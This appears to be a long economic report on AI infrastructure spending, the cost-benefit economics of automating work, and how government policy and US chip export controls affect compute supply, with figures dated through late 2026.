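Gartner warned in October 2026 that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030. An impairment is a loss that a company records when an asset is worth less than its accounts show. According to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), Gartner calculates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and earn a 12% return, but will receive at most $3.6 trillion. Gartner also predicts that over 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030.

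Whether the money will be available depends heavily on what share of customers' spending reaches the owners of data centres. UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030* reports Gartner's estimate that at most 30% does. This seems plausible, because if a software company paid half of its AI revenue to a laboratory and the laboratory spent 60% of that on compute, the share Anthropic spent in the third quarter, 30% would reach the data centre.

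Gartner's end date makes the gap look larger because chips bought in 2029 and 2030 will still be generating revenue after it. But Gartner does not expect owners to reach a 12% return before the end of 2032, even with the two extra years.

There is strong evidence of unmet demand in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company lacked capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term deals that cost much more than its long contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Google Cloud had also signed $561 billion of contracts for future services.

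Gartner's chief forecaster, John Lovelock, nevertheless claimed in October that there was more computing capacity than demand. Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy* quotes him as saying that AI companies give much of their processing power away. Free users do add to the load on data centres without showing that anyone would pay the full cost. But Anthropic is paying extra for capacity, which would be surprising if there were a general surplus.

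Even with a shortage in 2026, Gartner's warning about 2030 could still prove correct, because several times as much capacity could be running by then. The contracts are also weaker evidence of lasting demand than their size suggests. Google's $561 billion probably includes part of Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, so both figures depend on Anthropic's future sales. The best evidence that demand will last would be customers outside the AI industry paying enough to cover the cost of the compute they use.

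### How well analysts have forecast capex

Analysts have underestimated capex during this boom. In September 2025, they expected it to grow by 16% to 26% in 2026. TrendForce now estimates 98% growth at the major cloud companies, which would put spending 57% to 71% above those forecasts.

Analysts' estimates of 2027 spending have risen even more. Barron's found that the average forecast for each of the five hyperscalers had risen by 78% to 266%, or 183% on average, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade. The final forecast error isn't known yet, because the companies could still spend less than analysts now expect.

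Longer-term forecasts have changed quickly too. Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports that Gartner raised its 2030 forecast for spending on data centre systems by 58% in a single quarter. This is consistent with Gartner's warning about impairment, because companies can spend more on assets that later lose value.

The companies' own guidance has been more accurate over short periods. At the start of 2026, Meta forecast capex of $115–135 billion, and by October it had raised this to $135–145 billion, a 12% increase at the midpoint. Epoch AI's simple extrapolation predicted hyperscaler capex in the first quarter of 2026 to within 1%.

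Analysts seem to assume that growth will drop soon after the period covered by company guidance. UBS's forecast of 7% growth in 2028 fits this pattern, so it may again be too low. But raising every forecast would be risky, because the recent errors all occurred during a boom. Hyperscalers also had a large cash surplus in 2025 that some of them no longer have.

### What happened after earlier booms

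Railways and telecoms show that investment can collapse even when the technology succeeds. British railway investment peaked in 1847 and then fell for several years, and developers never built many of the lines that Parliament had approved. American telecoms companies cut their capital spending by roughly half in the three years after 2000. They had laid far more optical fibre than customers needed, so they could meet growing demand for years without laying much more.

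The historian John Turner, quoted by Mint, calls such episodes useful bubbles, because society keeps the infrastructure even if investors lose money. AI would leave less behind, because about two-thirds of the capital spending in Lee and Greenbaum's scenario goes to computing hardware that may need replacing after about five years, while railway track and fibre last for decades. A slump in orders might also be shorter than it was in telecoms, since surplus chips would lose their value sooner.

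A slump in spending would slow the growth of AI compute without immediately reversing it. For example, purchases of compute might grow 2.2-fold a year in 2026 and 2027, and spending might then halve in 2028. If each dollar bought 30% more compute than in 2027, companies would buy 65% as much compute as the year before. The total sold to date would grow by about 37% in 2028, when it would otherwise have more than doubled.

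### Signs that financing is tightening

Credit prices would probably change first. The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Set To Record Worst Day In Nearly Three Months*. Yields on neoclouds' debt had risen much further by then. Neoclouds pay for only a small share of AI capex, so a sharp rise in hyperscalers' borrowing costs would affect much more of it. A wider gap between interest rates on guaranteed and unguaranteed debt would show that lenders trusted the laboratories less.

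The amount of lending matters as well as its price. KSL reports that direct lending, a type of private credit, fell 28% in the third quarter compared with a year earlier, although the funds that make these loans had raised 35% more money from investors over the first nine months. The drop is weak evidence about AI because the figure covers loans to all industries and some borrowers had moved to cheaper bank-arranged loans. Cancelled bond sales, or suppliers having to guarantee a larger share of each deal, would be clearer signs that AI funding is tightening.

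UBS would expect a turning point if the laboratories' revenue growth slowed markedly, cloud companies used less of their capacity, or lower AI prices did not increase use enough. OpenAI's flat run rate is an early warning of slowing revenue growth, but Anthropic's growth and the cloud companies' results are evidence against a turning point.

Cuts to capex guidance would be the most direct evidence that money is running short, but they would probably come late. Alphabet and Meta were still planning to spend more after their free cash flow turned negative, and many of the data centres due to open in 2027 were already under construction.

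## Market incentives to build AI and to automate work

Alphabet and Meta kept raising their AI spending plans in 2026, even after their spending had overtaken their cash flow. This can make sense for a company even when the industry's average return looks poor, because it may lose existing business to a rival if it doesn't build. For companies that use AI, the model already costs very little for many office tasks, so the savings depend mainly on how long people spend checking and correcting its work. Surveys from 2026 show more large firms using AI widely, but no rise in the share reporting any effect on profit.

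### Why companies build when average returns look poor

An established company may invest in AI to protect its existing business. Suppose a company's search business is worth $1 trillion, and it expects to lose 10% of that value to AI rivals unless it spends $80 billion on AI. If the new AI products are worth only $30 billion, the investment loses $50 billion when judged on those products alone. But it also preserves $100 billion of the search business's value, so the company is $50 billion better off than if it had not invested.

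Building early can also give a company the option to expand later. It might pay $1 billion now for land, buildings and a grid connection, then decide in two years whether to spend $9 billion on chips. In this example, there is a 30% chance that strong demand will make the finished site worth $15 billion. Otherwise it would be worth only $5 billion, so the company wouldn't buy the chips. Its expected gain is 30% of $6 billion (the $15 billion site minus $9 billion for chips), minus the initial $1 billion, or $0.8 billion. If it committed the whole $10 billion now, it would expect to lose $2 billion. This is a reason to start early on power and buildings, which take years to get, but not to stockpile chips, which lose value while they sit unused.

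A third reason to build AI is the reward for leading the market. If four developers each spend $20 billion for an equal chance at a market worth $100 billion, each has an expected profit of $5 billion, although three of them will lose everything they spent. The reward is smaller if followers can quickly copy the leader's methods.

Asianet Newsable reports that Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said some AI spending may just be "table stakes", the minimum bet needed to stay in a game. He also expects some of the benefits to be hard to measure.

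### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B will each earn $50 billion from their existing systems if neither builds anything new. Either can build a larger system for $30 billion. If only one builds, it earns $95 billion before paying for the system, and the other earns $15 billion. If both build, each earns $60 billion before that cost. These are their profits after paying for any new system, in billions of dollars:

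| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 50, B 50 | A 15, B 65 |
| A builds | A 65, B 15 | A 30, B 30 |

A earns more by building, whether or not B builds. It earns 65 instead of 50 if B holds back, and 30 instead of 15 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had held back.

Companies A and B together spend $60 billion to raise their combined earnings from $100 billion to $120 billion, a very low return. But once B has decided to build, A can raise its own earnings from $15 billion to $60 billion by spending $30 billion. Industry-wide returns are therefore a poor guide to when a single company will stop investing.

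Neither company would build if each system cost more than $45 billion, while both would build and be better off if it cost less than $10 billion. Both would also gain at the original cost if their new systems attracted enough new customers to raise combined earnings above $160 billion.

Restraint is easier to sustain if the companies face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other is building. A company that broke an understanding to hold back would gain $15 billion at first, then lose $20 billion in every later round if its rival also built from then on. Holding back is more profitable if the company values a dollar in the next round at more than 43 cents today. Repeated rounds no longer sustain restraint if a single round of building gives a company a permanent lead. Restraint is also harder to sustain with more developers, and competition law may forbid them to agree on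 limits.

It is hard to tell how much of the real spending comes from this kind of rivalry. Cloud companies also had more customers in 2026 than they could serve, which would be a reason to build even without competitors.

### When automating a task saves money

For a firm that uses AI, automating a task saves money if:

wages saved > running cost + integration cost + checking cost + correction cost

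All of these amounts are per task. Running cost is the price of using the model. Integration cost is the firm's yearly spending on connecting the system to its software and training staff, divided by the number of tasks. Correction cost includes fixing the errors people find and dealing with the consequences of those they miss.

*From Hype to ROI* (2026) uses a simpler version for cybersecurity teams. It assumes that staff catch every wrong answer and redo the whole task by hand. If writing the request and checking the answer take 30% of the time the task takes by hand, AI saves time when more than 30% of its answers are right. A fairly unreliable model can therefore be useful if its mistakes are quick to spot.

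Now take a report that an employee paid $60 an hour writes in 90 minutes, at a cost of $90. The invented figures below show the cost per report with AI, before and after a tenfold fall in the price of the model:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Writing instructions (5 minutes) | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Checking the draft (25 minutes) | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Fixing errors (20% of drafts, 30 minutes each) | $6.00 | $6.00 |
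| Missed errors (1% of reports, $600 each) | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Integration ($60,000 a year, 10,000 reports) | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Total | $50.00 | $48.20 |

The fall in price lowers the total by less than 4%. Halving checking time would save $12.50 per report, about seven times as much.

Model costs are often this small in practice. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while AI agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. Making the agents free would have saved at most another 10% of the human price. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) also counts the time users spend waiting for an agent to finish, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. Waiting made up 58% to 98% of the combined cost of waiting and running the model. Using the full wage overstates the cost of waiting when users can do other work in the meantime.

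Cheaper models matter more for long tasks that use a lot of compute. At lower prices, a firm may also run several attempts and keep the best, which could reduce correction costs.

### How checking limits the gains

OpenAI's research shows how much checking can reduce the gains from AI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations that took experts an average of seven hours each. They also calculated the savings if an expert reviewed each result, had the model try again if it was unsatisfactory, and did the work by hand if that failed. When OpenAI announced the test, it described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. With review and repairs included, the speedup from GPT-5 was only 1.12 to 1.39 times, according to Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*.

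Lijo states the limit as a formula:

maximum speed-up = time without AI ÷ (time for instructions + waiting + checking)

The maximum for GPT-5 on these tasks is 3.6. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so experts should have less to redo. But even a perfect model couldn't exceed 3.6 if people took as long as before to review its work.

People may review less when they know a model is reliable. In Lijo's model, a person who balances the cost of checking against the cost of missed errors should check for:

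checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, and κ is the average time needed to find an error when a draft has one. Checking takes more time than it saves when q is below the threshold q†. If κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes and missing one loses 600 minutes, q† is about 0.85%. Reducing the model's error rate from 10% to 1% then cuts the optimal checking time from about 12 minutes to less than one.

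The firm still needs to know the error rate before it can safely stop checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, it would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. If it trusts the model too early, the time savings will look larger than they are until someone finds the mistakes. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking financial briefs. When he told it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment used one AI model as the reviewer, so it is only indirect evidence about people.

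Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work will keep falling as compute increases, while the cost of verifying that work will stay tied to human time. This would explain why AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge the result in seconds. It also implies that firms will be tempted to use unchecked work when someone else bears the cost of mistakes.

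Their argument is weaker where software can check the work, for example by running a program's tests. Firms can also use one AI system to check another, though Catalini and colleagues warn that both may miss the same errors.

### Which tasks are worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply a break-even test to a whole economy. Earlier studies had mostly assessed whether AI might be able to do a task. For 414 visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading X-rays, Svanberg and colleagues also examined whether automation would be worth the cost. They surveyed people familiar with the tasks about how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building it, and compared that cost with the wages the system could replace.

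In one example, a bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their duties, so a system that did this for them would save about $14,000 a year. Engineering alone would cost an estimated $1.8 million to build the system and $240,000 a year to maintain it.

At 2022 wages, the visual tasks worth automating made up only 23% of what US businesses paid for all visual tasks. That share would rise to only 49% if data and computing were free and the engineering team were much smaller, but to 88% if one system could do each task for the whole country.

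The team also simulated future adoption. If system costs halved every year, automation would be worthwhile for half of this work by 2026. If they fell by 10% a year, it would be worthwhile for less than half even in 2042. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* therefore predicts a first wave of automation where it is already worth the cost, then slower progress as firms wait for lower costs or new business models.

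These results are sensitive to the cost of high accuracy, which Svanberg and colleagues had to extrapolate for around 40% of the tasks. Their measures explained 11% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations from 2010 to 2020, slightly more than earlier measures of exposure to automation did.

The original model treated automation as all or nothing. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a successor by largely the same team, lets firms choose how accurate a system to buy. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy, so the cheapest choice is often to automate part of a task and leave the hard cases to people. The paper finds that about 11% of the pay for visual tasks is worth automating at individual firms. The drop from the original model's 23% probably reflects the new method more than any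 change in the economics.

A general language model is more like the system shared by a whole country, because its developer spreads the cost of training over millions of users. A small firm pays only for use, integration and checking. The bakery could afford a phone app, but its bakers would still have to photograph the flour.

Tests on language models tend to compare the cost and quality of individual tasks. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), AI agents did office tasks far more cheaply than people and generally faster, but the quality of their work was considerably lower. To estimate from such results what share of wages is worth automating, researchers would also need to measure how long it takes to bring the agents' work up to standard.

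### Robots, wages and interest rates

Physical automation spreads more slowly than software because every workplace needs its own machines. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, more than twice the number installed in 2014. By comparison, the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

A robot also has to be paid for before it does any work, so interest rates matter. Suppose one costs $200,000 to buy and install, lasts eight years, needs $20,000 of maintenance a year and replaces one worker per shift. The firm borrows the money and repays it in equal yearly amounts. The robot then breaks even at these levels of yearly pay per worker, including employer costs:

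| Interest rate | One shift a day | Two shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $48,500 | $24,200 |
| 5% | $50,900 | $25,500 |
| 10% | $57,500 | $28,700 |

For a worker who costs $50,000 a year, the robot is worth buying at 3% interest but not at 5%. If pay rises by 20%, it is worth buying even at 10% interest. Running a second shift matters more than either the lower interest rate or the higher pay, which helps explain why robots suit large factories that rarely stop. Better AI could make robots easier to program and more versatile, but it wouldn't make their motors and arms cheaper.

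Interest rates have much less effect on firms that pay for AI by the month. Higher wages increase the savings from AI but also make checking its work more expensive. In this report's example, a 20% pay rise would increase the saving from $40 to about $51. Taxes also change these calculations, because many countries tax wages and equipment differently.

The AI boom could make robots less attractive by helping to push up interest rates. Dimon warned that demand for capital from infrastructure, military spending and government deficits could raise rates.

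When a firm can't find workers, the wage understates the benefit of automation. If an unfilled job would have produced $80,000 of output after other costs, a robot that costs $51,000 a year is worth buying even if the job paid only $50,000.

### Ageing and automation

*Demographics and Automation* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, tests whether labour shortages lead to automation. They argue that middle-aged workers do much of the physical work in factories, so these workers become scarce and expensive when a population ages. Countries that aged faster had more industrial robots and more patents for automation technology. Germany, Japan and South Korea, for example, were ageing faster than the United States and used more robots per industrial worker.

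Ageing countries might have more robots for other reasons, such as having more car factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore compared industries within countries, and found that robots increased most in industries that relied on middle-aged workers and had more work that robots could do. They also used birth rates from decades earlier to predict ageing, since robots could not have affected those birth rates.

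The findings support forecasts of faster factory automation in ageing countries, including China. They are weaker evidence about office work, because many people can keep doing desk jobs at ages when factory work becomes too hard.

### Forecasting adoption

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few potential users remain. Forecasters commonly use the logistic curve:

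share of firms using it = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

L is the highest share adoption will reach, k is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of L.

L, the share of firms that will eventually use AI, is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The question was the same both times, so its wording can't explain the increase. If every firm will eventually use AI, a logistic curve through these two points reaches 50% in late 2029. If adoption will stop at 40%, the curve reaches only 36% by then. A straight line reaches 42%. Two surveys are too few to show which forecast is right, and sampling error adds further doubt.

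Adoption figures also depend on who is counted. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey work for organisations that regularly use AI. More than a third of the respondents were from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, whereas most US firms are tiny. Svanberg and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which fewer than 6% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 18% of workers.

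Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Over half the population uses it in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The share expecting cuts in the next year has since risen to 39%. If these respondents are overestimating by the same proportion as last year's, about 17% will report cuts.

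### Why profits can stay flat while AI revenue grows

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from large companies said their organisations were scaling AI agents (using them more widely after trials), up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. But the share of all respondents who attributed any profit before interest and taxes to AI was unchanged at 37%. Meanwhile, revenue at the leading AI laboratories was growing several-fold a year.

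These trends are compatible partly because the survey counts organisations rather than their spending. If the same 37 firms out of 100 triple their spending on AI, the laboratories earn much more, but the survey result stays at 37%. Michael Chui of McKinsey notes that firms' use of tokens has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. One in five respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, yet 60% expected their organisation to invest more in the next year.

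Some of the laboratories' revenue is money that firms used to spend on other things. Almost a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. If a firm moves $1 million of spending from a software supplier to an AI laboratory, the laboratory's revenue rises but the firm's profit stays the same.

Competition can also keep profits flat even when AI saves money. If a firm and all its rivals cut their costs by 5%, they may have to lower prices by almost as much, so customers get most of the benefit. No firm can safely stop paying for AI, because its costs would then be higher than its rivals'.

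A less favourable explanation is that AI saves less time than people think. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but people can misjudge their own productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI. Lijo's reanalysis of the same 246 tasks gives a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the average is calculated. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is better evidence that time savings should be measured directly than that AI still slows developers down.

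If AI helps an employee finish a report an hour early, profit rises only if the firm uses the hour for something valuable or pays for fewer hours. Among survey respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant, nearly three-quarters said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. This doesn't prove that redesign raises profits, since better-run companies may be more likely both to redesign their work and to profit from AI.

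The amount that existing customers spend is therefore more useful for forecasting AI labs' revenue than the share of firms that use AI. Customers that pay to keep up with competitors may continue for years without higher profits, but those still experimenting can cancel much more easily.

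## Government policy, geopolitical shocks, local opposition and safety pauses

Governments can raise or lower the supply of every physical input to AI. AI companies also sometimes stop using their own chips for safety reasons. Restrictions on supply can take effect within months, but policies meant to increase it often take years because factories and power lines have to be built. In late 2026, bans on new data centres were delaying only a few per cent of planned US capacity. US export controls were limiting the compute available to Chinese companies, but other customers were waiting to buy the same chips. A crisis over Taiwan would probably reduce the world's chip supply far more than any of these policies.

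### What each policy changes

The delays below are approximate, and several follow from how long it takes to build factories, data centres and power lines.

| Policy | Input it changes | Direction | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory subsidies | Chip-making capacity | Up | 4 to 5 years |
| Tax write-offs for equipment | Companies' cash | Up | Within a year |
| Public compute | Chips for researchers outside big companies | Up slightly | 1 to 2 years |
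| Faster permits | Power and data centres | Up | 1 to 5 years |
| Export controls | Chips in the target country | Down there, often up elsewhere | Weeks, or longer if buyers have stockpiles |
| Tariffs | Chips and equipment per dollar | Down | Weeks to months |
| Grid rules | Power connections | Down for speculators, sometimes up for real projects | Months to years |
| Safety law | Permission to train or release models | Mostly down | About a year |

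Subsidies change the location of new chip factories faster than they change world chip output. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The United States has since raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%, but a factory started because of the higher credit would add little capacity before 2030.

Public compute is small compared with private compute. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI had about 300 times as much compute at the end of that year. A machine of Isambard-AI's size can help university researchers a lot without affecting the pace of work at the leading laboratories.

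A tariff on chips raises the cost of building a data centre. If chips are 60% of that cost, a 25% tariff raises the total by 15%, so the same budget buys 13% less. Exemptions can matter more than the headline rate, since a tariff that exempts chips for domestic data centres has little effect on the domestic supply of compute.

Faster permits remove only one of the delays developers face. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that the US Senate approved a bill on 19 November to speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines. The bill would also make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. A developer with a quicker permit would still have to wait for turbines and transformers.

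### Taxes on machines and on workers

Taxes can make automation profitable even when a machine is no cheaper than a worker before tax. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective US tax on labour was 25.5% to 33.5%. The effective tax on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after a 2017 tax reform.

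Suppose a worker and a machine could each do a job for $50,000 before tax. A 28% tax raises the worker's cost to $64,000, while a 5% tax raises the machine's to $52,500. The firm would still choose the machine if it cost $60,000 before tax, although society would use more resources for the same work.

In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best possible one would raise employment by about 4% and labour's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.1% to 2%. These results come from a model rather than an actual reform, and they predate current AI systems.

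US law has since increased the tax advantage of buying equipment. The 2017 reform let companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profit in the year they bought it. The deductible share had fallen to 40% by the beginning of 2025, but a law passed in July 2025 permanently restored the full deduction.

For AI companies, the main effect is that tax savings come earlier. At a 21% tax rate, a company that buys $100 of servers saves $21 of tax in the first year, instead of $4.20 under the standard five-year schedule. It would have saved the rest later anyway, so at an 8% discount rate the change is worth only about $2.60. But a company that spends $100 billion on servers keeps an extra $16.8 billion of cash in the first year, which helps when capital spending has overtaken cash flow. Laboratories and neoclouds without taxable profits benefit much less at first.

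A firm that rents AI by the month can already deduct the cost immediately, as it can with wages. Renting AI has a tax advantage over hiring because the firm owes payroll taxes on an employee's pay but not on a software subscription.

### What export controls restrict

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can refuse it or attach conditions.

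In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut off China's supply of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (BIS, 2024) extended US law to more goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which lets BIS restrict sales by South Korean memory makers. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rule aims to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. The rule took effect on 2 December, with a deadline of 31 December for some items. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM beforehand, which delayed the ban's effect on their chip production.

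For several years, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited this, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it and took about 18 months to replace it.

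The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The same limit applies to companies from other countries under US arms embargoes. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

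TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. At 25% utilisation, these could perform roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, about 1/500 of Grok 4's estimated training compute. A Chinese company could still rent enough compute for small experiments or a modest service, but not enough to train a leading model.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that starts serving a large Chinese customer needs permission even if it bought its chips years ago. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators with such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Chips sent to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need licences too, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for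 companies headquartered in the US.

Courts may have to decide whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously told companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also asked Congress for a law giving it that power. The House passed a bill to do so in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate.

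### Why permission to sell H200s produced few sales

The Trump administration relaxed its export control on Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best, while tightening some other controls. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) then moved license applications to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to US customers for domestic use.

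Sales took much longer. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in late February that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China. By mid-May, about ten Chinese companies had US approval, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) found that no chips had shipped. China's government was restricting imports to encourage its companies to use Chinese processors.

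Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, it said it had stopped shipping the chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Nvidia gave no reason. Reuters had reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China.

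The quarter's $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong. If an H200 costs $25,000, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Most of the chips in Hong Kong were probably not part of that quarter's sales, or the reported number is too high.

### Estimating the effect on China's compute

Analysts can't read China's compute from company accounts, so they have to add up several sources:

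available compute = legal imports + smuggled chips + Chinese-made chips + compute rented abroad

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia reports its sales. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so even if all 600,000 waiting H200s entered China, they would add only 600,000 H100 equivalents, about 3% of the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The supply of HBM limits how many AI chips China can make. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM before the ban. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so this would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Each has roughly four-fifths of an H100's peak speed, so together they would equal about 1.3 million H100s. That is less computing power than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Once the stockpile is gone, every million stacks that Chinese manufacturers produce will be enough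 for another 125,000 of these chips.

If a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies is even roughly right, stopping China from renting compute abroad affects it several times as much as the H200 decision did. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports Jefferies' forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, and 2.5 H100e per chip, that would be about 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e, though some of the lost sales might involve customers who aren't Chinese.

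Most of this compute would go to buyers elsewhere. Nvidia has a backlog of orders from them, so it expects the rule not to reduce its total revenue. Export controls therefore matter much more for forecasts of Chinese AI than for forecasts of world compute.

Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. This is evidence that developers can get around the controls, but it doesn't show how many chips they used, or whether they smuggled them in or rented them in another country.

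### Do controls slow China or strengthen its chip industry?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its orders pay for Huawei's next chip. Huang had a commercial interest in this argument, but it could still be true.

An invented example shows how the two effects could play out. Without controls, China imports 2 million H100e a year and makes 1 million in the first year, growing 40% annually. With controls, it gets only 0.5 million from abroad, but its own production grows 70% a year. All figures are in millions of H100e:

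| Year | Added without controls | Added with controls | Total without | Total with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 8.9 | 20.9 | 21.4 |

For the first four years, the controls leave China with less compute than it would have without them, and from the fifth year on they leave it with more. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI before the fifth year might favour the controls even if Huang is right about the long run.

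This result depends on Chinese factories being able to expand faster. If production grows at 40% in both cases, China adds 1.5 million fewer H100e every year for as long as the controls last. Controls on HBM and chip-making equipment are meant to prevent faster expansion, so Huang's argument is stronger against a ban on finished chips than against the whole set of restrictions.

Events in 2026 also weaken his argument. China's government held back H200 imports even when the United States allowed them, so Chinese chipmakers would have had some protection from Nvidia anyway. But a government may be more determined to replace American chips after seeing how suddenly Washington can cut them off.

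Chinese companies act as though the controls hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. He too has an interest in the rule's repeal, but his complaint and companies' efforts to rent chips abroad suggest that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate substitute. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI so far, but it is too early to know whether the effect will last.

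China can also retaliate. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until the end of November. These minerals go into some electronic and optical components, so a renewed ban could raise costs for suppliers outside China.

### How much capacity data centre bans delay

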